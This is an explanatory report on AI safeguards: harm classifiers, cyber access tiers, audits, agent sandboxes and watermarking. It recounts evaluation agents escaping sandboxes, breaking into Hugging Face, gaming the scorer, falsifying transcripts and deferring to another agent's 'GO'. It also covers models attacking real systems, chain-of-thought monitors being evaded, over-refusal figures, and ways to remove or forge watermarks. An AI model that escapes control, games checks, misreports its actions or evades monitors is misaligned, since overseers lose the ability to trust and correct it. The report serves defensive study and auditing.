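About one in 106 of the conversations that the quick classifier flags is harmful, compared with nearly half of those still flagged after the thorough check. The company can use a classifier that needs much more compute for the thorough check because it runs on about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million. The thorough check misses about five more harmful conversations, bringing the total missed to about ten.

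The calculation assumes that the thorough classifier can catch the quick one's mistakes. If the two make similar mistakes and the check keeps 20% of the false alarms, 2,000 remain instead of 100. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe's scores and a separate classifier's than between the scores of two separate classifiers. The probe's errors are therefore more independent, which makes it better to pair with a classifier.

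Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. If only 100 of the 10 million were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. Other classifiers may raise many more false alarms. *Exstill* (2026) reports that its own classifier flagged 9.8% of harmless benchmark items and that three public ones flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. At 9.8%, 10 million harmless requests would produce 980,000 false alarms, but the rates on ordinary traffic could be much lower because benchmarks often include borderline cases.

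Live traffic also provides very little information about how many harmful conversations a filter misses. If staff read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, they would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the ten harmful ones that escaped. A figure such as "catches 95%" therefore has to come from red teaming, and its accuracy depends on how closely the red team imitates real misusers.

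### Thresholds, human review and privacy

The right threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what happens after it is flagged. In Anthropic's system, a high score from the probe only triggers a closer check, so the company can set that threshold low. The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to that check in December 2025. Refusing all of it would have made the product far less useful, but the system as a whole flagged only 0.05% for refusal.

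Suspending an account should take much more evidence. If the company in the example suspended a user for every flag from the quick classifier, it would suspend about 105 innocent users for each guilty one, assuming one conversation per user. Waiting for repeated flags helps, but less than it might seem. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a user who has 1,000 harmless conversations in a year has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A microbiologist will probably set off more alarms than most people, so five flags on her account may just reflect her job.

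A threshold may also produce more false alarms in use than it did in testing. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical correction for this, tested on email, 2% of which was phishing. With one classifier, the correction removed 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails (plausible range 10 to 43). Its guarantee holds only if new messages resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The paper also found that some language models produced only 10 or 11 distinct scores when used as classifiers. Moving the threshold by one score may then change the false-alarm rate a great deal, so a company can't fine-tune it.

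False alarms are the greatest burden at the human review stage. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, the quick classifier's flags in the example would take about 840 hours to read, while those left after the thorough check would take 16. If the 10 million conversations are one day's traffic, the first set would require about 105 full-time reviewers and the second would require two. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start clearing flags without reading the conversations carefully.

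False alarms also intrude on privacy. Even with both classifiers, staff would read about 100 harmless conversations to find 90 harmful ones, and some of the harmless ones might concern a user's health or a company's secrets. Keeping logs longer helps reviewers connect related conversations, but it also exposes more data if the logs are stolen.

Some business customers avoid this by arranging zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers, making later review much harder. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warned when it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber that it might limit permissive models for these customers and on outside platforms where it knows less about the user and the purpose. For GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model for finding software flaws, OpenAI requires projects with zero data retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

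### Identity checks and GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

The text of a request may not reveal whether it is legitimate. A bank's security team and a thief can both ask for a program that exploits the same software flaw. Companies therefore relax restrictions for some users after checking who they are.

OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for individual cybersecurity users in February 2026 and added more levels of access in April. Anthropic was stricter at first, giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved to three levels of access in October, a week after Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, offering it to vetted defenders first.

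OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue is for general defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and checking patches. Red is for advanced work, such as authorised attacks on a client's systems. The table shows the rules OpenAI listed in late November.

| Approval | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | No access |
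| Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Standard safeguards | No access |
| Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

The exception for GPT-6 Astra covers Blue users whose organisation has Red approval.

Fortune (2026) reports that the small group of testers with access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions at launch included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access through Blue, and Riley reports that in early November it was extending early Astra access to more organisations and to individual researchers. But the late-November rules gave most Blue users only the standard version of Astra's safeguards, so knowing that someone has access to Astra isn't enough to know what it will do for them.

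Approved users face other controls instead of the refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists identity verification, monitoring, limits on use and signed legal statements. From September, OpenAI also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key, so that a stolen password is not enough. By default, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved networks, which makes a stolen access key harder to use. None of this stops an approved employee with bad intentions, who can be caught only through monitoring. Some companies without access can still get help from the models. Under a scheme described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, an approved partner does the work for its customer and keeps control of the model.

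These restrictions also block legitimate researchers' work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models had often refused many defenders' requests. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced cybersecurity requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but the model itself still refused nearly all the requests. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how often routine defensive work fails.

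OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also claims that the model refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can be true, because filters and monitors outside the model can interrupt more work even if the model itself refuses less.

Independent researchers have the fewest options. In August OpenAI described Red as open to approved individuals. By late November only businesses could apply, although some individuals had access as an exception. Shutting out capable researchers may leave flaws undiscovered. Riley reports that early work with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. OpenAI restricts access because the same skill would help an attacker.

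### What outsiders can check through the public service

Besides counting refusals, a tester with an ordinary account can look for signs of particular filters. An answer that begins normally and then breaks off suggests that an output classifier stopped it.

Testers have to record exactly how they sent each request, because two people could test the same model from the same organisation and get different results. Daybreak approval does not reduce refusals until an administrator enables it and the user switches it on for the request. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces applies standard safeguards to the GPT-6.1 Terra model even where another interface can offer fewer refusals. Readers also have to check whether the safeguards were on at all. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports results with the cyber safeguards disabled, so those results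 don't describe the public product.

Outsiders with only public access can't see the classifiers' thresholds. If a dangerous request gets through, they can't tell whether it scored just below the threshold, which might need only a small adjustment, or close to zero, which might need new training data. They also can't see whether the service routed any requests to a more thorough classifier, or which ones.

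Claims about rare errors are impractical to test this way. If 0.05% of harmless requests are wrongly refused, a tester would need to send about 6,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. The tester would also have to invent these requests, which might not resemble real traffic, whereas the company can measure the refusal rate on its actual users.

Outside testers also cannot see the company's logs or later reviews. They can discover that the company suspended one account, but not how many alarms it ignored on others or how long the average review took. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

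### When a later change makes a finding stale

Configuration drift occurs when changes to a running service's settings make it differ from the version someone tested. Suppose an auditor finds on Monday that a filter catches 95% of dangerous questions. On Thursday, after complaints about false alarms, an engineer raises the filter's threshold, and it now catches 85%. The model has the same name and the auditor's report is still on the company's website, but the report's main finding is no longer true.

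A filter can also become less effective even if nobody changes it. A linear probe depends on the activations of one particular model, so training that model further could make the probe's scores unreliable. Attackers may discover a new jailbreak, or the company may connect the model to a new product that sends it different kinds of requests. The change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) lists two updates to the card in the month of release. On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents powered by Astra, because the original card had no information on the safety of that product.

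Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when a key condition is no longer met. For the filter in the example, the auditor would record the filter's version and threshold, and the model and products the filter covered. The company would then have to report any change to these or let the auditor monitor them automatically.

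An outsider without that access can repeat the same test at regular intervals. Each round needs many requests, as when comparing checkpoints. With 100 requests per round, a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% is only about 1.3 standard errors, but with 500 it is about 3. The tester should add new requests to each round, because companies fix the jailbreaks they know about. OpenAI retests Astra against those it found earlier, so an old set of attacks may keep failing while new ones succeed. Repeated tests can show that a service's behaviour has changed, but proving which model and filter it runs requires cryptographic or hardware methods.

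## Limiting what AI agents can reach and do

An agent is a model that acts through software tools. When a user asks it to fix a bug, the model writes a command, for example to open a file. A program called a harness runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hours. Chatbot filters check for dangerous text, but they can miss a harmful command that looks ordinary, such as one that deletes the wrong folder. Companies that run agents therefore also limit which systems the commands can affect.

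### The ordinary controls

Most of these limits come from ordinary computer security. An agent should work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs. If the agent wrecks the sandbox, the owner can delete it and start another.

The sandbox needs a list of permitted network addresses, with all other connections blocked. A firewall outside the sandbox should enforce the list, because an agent that took control of the sandbox could change a list stored inside it. An agent could still reach blocked addresses through any permitted service that has internet access.

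Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that open other systems. A narrow credential opens only what the task requires, and a short-lived one expires within hours, so it is little use to anyone who finds it later. If each agent has its own credential, staff can see in the logs which agent used it and can cancel it without interrupting the other agents.

A person should approve irreversible actions, such as sending a payment or publishing a file. But if an agent runs 300 commands per task and needs approval for each, its supervisor will soon stop reading them. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a compromise used in Codex, where a second model reviews commands that need extra permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user to confirm them.

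A complete log contains the agent's instructions, its chain of thought, and every command, result and network connection. The agent should not be able to access the system that writes the log. Monitors, which may be simple rules or other models, read the log as the agent works and can raise an alarm or block a command before it runs. Staff also need a way to stop all agents at once, cancel the agents' credentials and cut their connections. If staff don't rehearse this shutdown, they may discover during an emergency that it misses some agents.

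### Permissions for one repair job

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a rounding error in its billing program. The agent can work on a branch, a separate line of changes that does not affect the main code until someone merges it. The company could set the permissions like this:

| | Grant | Withhold | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reading this repository, writing to one new branch | The main branch, all other repositories | Every file the agent reads or changes |
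| Tests | Running them on invented customer data | Real customer data, changes to the tests that judge the repair | Every command and its full output |
| Network | A fixed set of approved software packages | The rest of the internet and the company's internal network | Every connection, including blocked attempts |
| Credentials | One key for this branch, valid for a few hours | Keys to cloud accounts or payments, the power to create new keys | Every use and every refusal |
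| Release | Proposing the repair | Merging or releasing it | Who approved it, and which version |

The server that holds the repository should refuse to merge the repair until a person has approved it. An instruction in the prompt to wait for approval isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. The log should record refused requests and blocked connections, because a series of them may be the first sign that an agent is trying to get around its restrictions.

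These limits also help if someone hides instructions in the bug report that tell the agent to send customer records to an outside address. An agent that obeyed would have no real records to send and no connection to send them over. It could still write a security flaw into the repair, and the flaw would run with the billing program's full permissions after release. The person who approves the repair therefore has to read the code as well as check that the tests pass.

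### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents attack practice software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but could get software packages from an OpenAI-hosted service that could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They also used it to exchange messages, although they were meant to work separately. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

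The isolation failed because it depended on a service that many agents shared. They also shared a credential for it, and in May agents had used this credential to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

Staff missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent's messages and its forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and restricted the requests agents could make to it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back online the next day. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came 11 days later, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed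 the break-in.

Monitoring could have shortened that delay. OpenAI had turned off its filters against cyberattacks, as is usual in a capability evaluation, but it wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors either. Monitors that only watch don't lower a model's score, so OpenAI had no need to leave them out of the test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting this behaviour, so their results don't show how well they would catch an unfamiliar kind of attack.

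The choice of tasks made the incident worse. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents also accepted each other's authority. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems outside the exercise, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

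OpenAI has since begun to restrict its research systems to a short list of approved network destinations. It is placing two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk code, so a flaw in one should not open a route to the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI has also adopted the 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity and is working on a system that ends a test if the staff on call do not respond.

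The response also showed why a company should rehearse a shutdown. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the family of models behind the attack had been shut down. They later found another checkpoint from that family that was receiving a little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

### What investigators learned from the logs

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

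Wijk and colleagues established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected a July report in Fortune (2026) that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. The agents already had a way to produce the hidden text, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it.

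To test whether their records were complete, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message-board activity. An auditor can use the same method wherever two records should describe the same events. The first set of about 285 transcripts would not have supported that conclusion, because OpenAI staff had picked them by searching for signs of intrusion. On a later visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by a simple search for use of the message board.

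The logs were not fully trustworthy. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command or its result was not the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This is a strong reason to record an agent's actions from outside its sandbox.

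Nobody could read so much text in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

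OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed scope also left out the safeguards and OpenAI's planned fixes, and the investigators could not run new experiments on the research model that drove the attack. They therefore could not say how the model's behaviour arose in training, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a pattern. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California, which is suing OpenAI, alleges the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control".

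### Breaches during misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 runs and found three incidents. All three happened in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the environment.

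Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

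Anthropic named two missing controls that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: a careful check of every route to the internet before the tests, and real-time monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to follow new rules:

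- Verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and keep the key to the model's API outside it.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what the model may attack and which networks it may use.
- Monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox leaks, the factual version becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated ones.

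While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first review had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In September, it also withdrew its earlier view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

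Newer models did better but still need external limits. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident dates.

OpenAI's models were involved in similar incidents at two testing partners. At Irregular, a model broke into a real website whose address matched a fictional target, again because the test environment was open to the internet by mistake. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards to it. Customers who hire a shared testing company also take on the risk of its configuration errors.

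The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. Its prompt named the networks the agents could attack but did not cover how they could use the internet. OpenAI reports that the institute identified 19 events outside the intended scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which, among other things, registered accounts with outside services, according to OpenAI. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Without such monitoring, Anthropic's January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. In response to the institute's findings, OpenAI reviewed how it agrees with its testers on scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions.

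### How far to rely on the chain of thought

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that review the chain of thought afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated and the monitors accepted this. A chain of thought can therefore mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

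Newer models may also reveal less. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes could while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol, according to Forkast. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

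These findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to hide, and OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, weaker detection could explain some of the drop. If a model commits 100 serious violations and a monitor's catch rate falls from 95% to 80%, alarms fall by only 16%, which could be mistaken for better behaviour, while missed violations rise from 5 to 20.

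An alarm from a chain-of-thought monitor is still useful evidence, but the absence of alarms is now weaker evidence that an agent is behaving well. Keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought during training removes only one cause of hidden reasoning. Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability "has no good substitute now".

Changes in model design could make the problem worse. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a network that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

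Sandboxes, network limits and narrow credentials don't depend on what the model writes, so a company can keep using them as its monitors weaken. To judge how much the monitors still add, an assessor should ask for their catch rates on the current model, measured once when they can see the chain of thought and once when they can see only the agent's actions.

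## Marking AI output so that it can be identified

Filters and sandboxes work only where the developer runs the model. Once a user pastes an answer into an essay or posts a generated picture, the developer loses control of it, and a teacher or newspaper may want to know where it came from. Developers have three ways to help identify the source. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content's words, pixels or sound. Signed metadata is a statement about a file's origin, stored in the file with a digital signature. The developer can also keep a record of what its models generated and compare a suspect text or picture with it.

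| | Watermark | Signed metadata | Developer's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence is | In the content | Attached to the file | On the developer's servers |
| Who can check it | Whoever has access to a detector | Anyone with software that reads the format | The developer |
| How it gets lost | Heavy rewriting, or regenerating an image | Copying the content without the metadata, as in a screenshot | Deletion |

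The developer's record is the least useful to outsiders, because only the developer can search it. It also has gaps, since the developer keeps nothing for customers with zero data retention.

### A text watermark, step by step

A language model often has several acceptable next words. After "the weather today is", both "warm" and "cool" may fit. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a way to use this freedom to leave a pattern:

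1. The developer chooses a secret key, which is a long random number.
2. Before each new word, a program combines the key with the preceding text and uses the result to split the vocabulary into favoured words and the rest. The split looks random and changes from word to word.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the model's scores for the favoured words, then picks a word as usual. If "warm" and "cool" fit equally well, the favoured one will probably win. If only one word fits, it wins whether or not it is favoured.
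4. A detector with the same key recreates the split at each position in a finished text and counts the favoured words. It doesn't need the model or the prompt.

Someone writing without the model will use favoured words only as often as chance predicts. Let *g* be the number of favoured words the detector finds, *T* the number of words it tests, and γ the share of favoured words expected by chance. The detector calculates

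z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The top of the fraction is the surplus of favoured words, and the bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If γ is 0.5, an unmarked text of 200 words would contain 100 favoured words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A count of 130 gives z = 4.24, and about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score at least that high. If someone rewrites the text and the count falls to 110, z falls to 1.41. About one unmarked text in 13 would score at least that high, so the result does not show that the text was marked.

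A weak signal can still be detected if the text is long enough. If 65% of the words are favoured, as in the original text, the detector needs about 178 words to reach z = 4. At 55%, as in the rewritten version, it needs 1,600. Rewriting that hides the mark in a paragraph can therefore fail to hide it in a long report.

In theory, a threshold of z = 4 wrongly flags 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cautions that the formula behind this rate is an approximation and that the real rate is higher. The formula also assumes that each word is independent of the others, which is wrong for a text that keeps repeating the same phrases.

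### SynthID and textGrain on text

Google DeepMind's SynthID is a family of watermarks for text, images, video and sound. The text version draws several candidate words from the model's probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, each candidate gets a 0 or a 1 that depends on the key and the preceding words. A 1 beats a 0, ties are broken at random, and the overall winner becomes the next word. The detector recomputes these numbers for the finished text and averages them. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text. If the model is nearly certain of the next word, all the candidates are the same and the tournament adds no watermark.

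Google has marked text from its Gemini products this way since 2024. It compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live responses, some marked and some not, and reported no difference. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would mark all its text with a version of SynthID, and that users could not turn this off. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and many complained that the watermark would spoil the code Claude writes.

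Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday tested that complaint in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). They had no access to an unmarked version of Claude, so they used Google's published code on two open-weight models. The models answered 500 questions and 364 programming problems with and without the watermark. The researchers set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
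|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked code outscores unmarked code (guessing gives 50%) | 55% | 57% |
| Programs that work, with watermark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that work, without watermark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

The watermark changed the prose no more than a different random seed did. It lowered one model's share of correct code by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on the other's. Detection was the bigger problem with code, because code leaves little choice between words. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. The figures may understate what Google or Anthropic can detect, since Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average for detection, while Google's release also includes a trained detector.

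OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It applies to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and API customers anywhere can switch it on for some models. Some earlier watermarks fix a model's randomness so firmly that it tends to give the same answer to the same prompt. With textGrain, the developer limits how much of that randomness the watermark may use. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) notes that this limit makes the watermark harder to detect.

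In OpenAI's own tests of textGrain, also at a 1% false-positive rate, the detector identified about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. The models, texts and detectors all differed from those in the SynthID tests, so the much higher detection rates may not mean that textGrain is better. OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the alternatives it tried, including SynthID, but it gave no figures for the comparison, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that two outside research groups had only just received access and had not begun testing.

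A 1% false-positive rate is too high to justify accusing individuals. Suppose a school checks 1,000 short answers, 20 of which came from ChatGPT. At OpenAI's rates for 200-token texts, the detector would flag 16 of those 20 and about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the accused students would be innocent. Even a correct detection may mislead, because Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that text can carry Claude's mark if Claude only proofread or translated it.

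### Images and signed metadata

For images, SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to the pixels and another to recognise the resulting pattern. In Google's tests, the mark generally survived compression, resizing and light cropping, according to TechCabal's *What is SynthID, and how does it detect AI-generated images?* (2026). By October 2026 Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos, up from 100 billion in May. OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted SynthID.

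Deliberate removal is a harder test for a watermark than ordinary editing. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark that tests invisible image watermarks against 34 kinds of attack, found that little of a mark remains when newly generated content replaces most of the original signal. *MarkNull* (2026) tested SynthID on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3, and the mark failed against the more advanced attacks. The sample is too small to give a precise failure rate, but it shows that a determined person can remove the mark.

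The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. When a camera or image generator saves a file, it records how it made the content, computes a short digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the content has changed since, but a valid signature does not prove that the signer told the truth. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry.

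C2PA can also support a claim that a photo is genuine, which an AI watermark cannot do. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs pictures in its camera app, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026). However, metadata is easy to lose, even by accident. For example, a screenshot is a new file without the original's record. OpenAI has attached C2PA metadata to generated images since 2024, and in May 2026 it began adding the SynthID watermark as well. The watermark may survive a screenshot, but it cannot hold some of the details that metadata can.

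### Removing, forging and avoiding a mark

Light editing quickly weakens a text watermark. In OpenAI's tests on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%. Each split of the vocabulary depends on the preceding words, so changing one word can disrupt the signal at several positions. Having another model paraphrase the whole text removes much more of the signal, and translation removes the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that anyone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality.

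Someone could also forge a company's mark on text its model never wrote, for example to embarrass the company or discredit a human author. MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) describes researchers who worked out the approximate rules of five watermarks by prompting the marked models many times and comparing the answers with normal text. A forger may not need the rules, because changing a few words in a marked answer can reverse its meaning and leave most of the mark intact. A study by the European Commission (2026) therefore assesses marking techniques on both how hard the mark is to forge and how well it survives editing.

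People can also avoid the watermark by running an open-weight model themselves. The program that picks each word adds the watermark, and whoever runs the model can change that program to leave it out. The lack of a watermark therefore never shows that a person wrote something.

### Who gets to use the detector

A public detector lets a journalist check a picture before printing it. It also lets someone who wants to remove the mark alter a copy, test it, and keep altering it until the detector finds nothing. A detector that returns a score makes this easier than one that returns only yes or no, because the score shows whether each change helped.

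But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how well the mark works. *MarkNull* could measure SynthID's weakness because Google offers a public check in its Gemini app. On 7 October 2026 Google also opened its SynthID Detector website to the public. Users need a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, according to InfoCom's *Η Google καθιστά προσβάσιμο το εργαλείο επαλήθευσης περιεχομένου με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). This requirement would let Google limit how often each person tests a file. Reports differ on whether the site accepts text. InfoCom lists only images, video and audio, while *Google rolls out public AI detection tool as watermarking race heats up* (2026) includes text.

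OpenAI restricts its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because it can miss watermarks and produce false positives. Anthropic has promised a public detection service. Nemecek and colleagues want detectors to report scores, and want companies to publish how strongly they apply the watermark and whether they switch it off for predictable text such as code. They argue that publishing these settings would not help people remove the mark. They also point to designs that let anyone check a mark with a public key but not forge one, although people could still use such a detector to remove the mark by trial and error.

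Outsiders without a detector can look for indirect signs of a watermark. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried this on Claude Fable 5.1, whose output Anthropic says is watermarked. The test asks the model to write a sentence ending in a number and then pick one of four words, such as names of fruit. If the watermark uses a fixed secret key, the number should shift the choice in the same direction regardless of how the sentence begins. None of the first ten versions of the test found such a shift, possibly because SynthID leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding words have already occurred. If Anthropic's version also checks the prompt for those words, the watermark won't affect the choice of fruit when the model copies the number from the prompt.

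Desyatirikov then had the model assemble a 40-digit number itself. The share of answers naming the fruit Fable chose most often now varied by 57 percentage points with the last digit. It varied by only 7 and 12 points in two Claude models that Anthropic did not yet list as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict under the test plan was "inconclusive".

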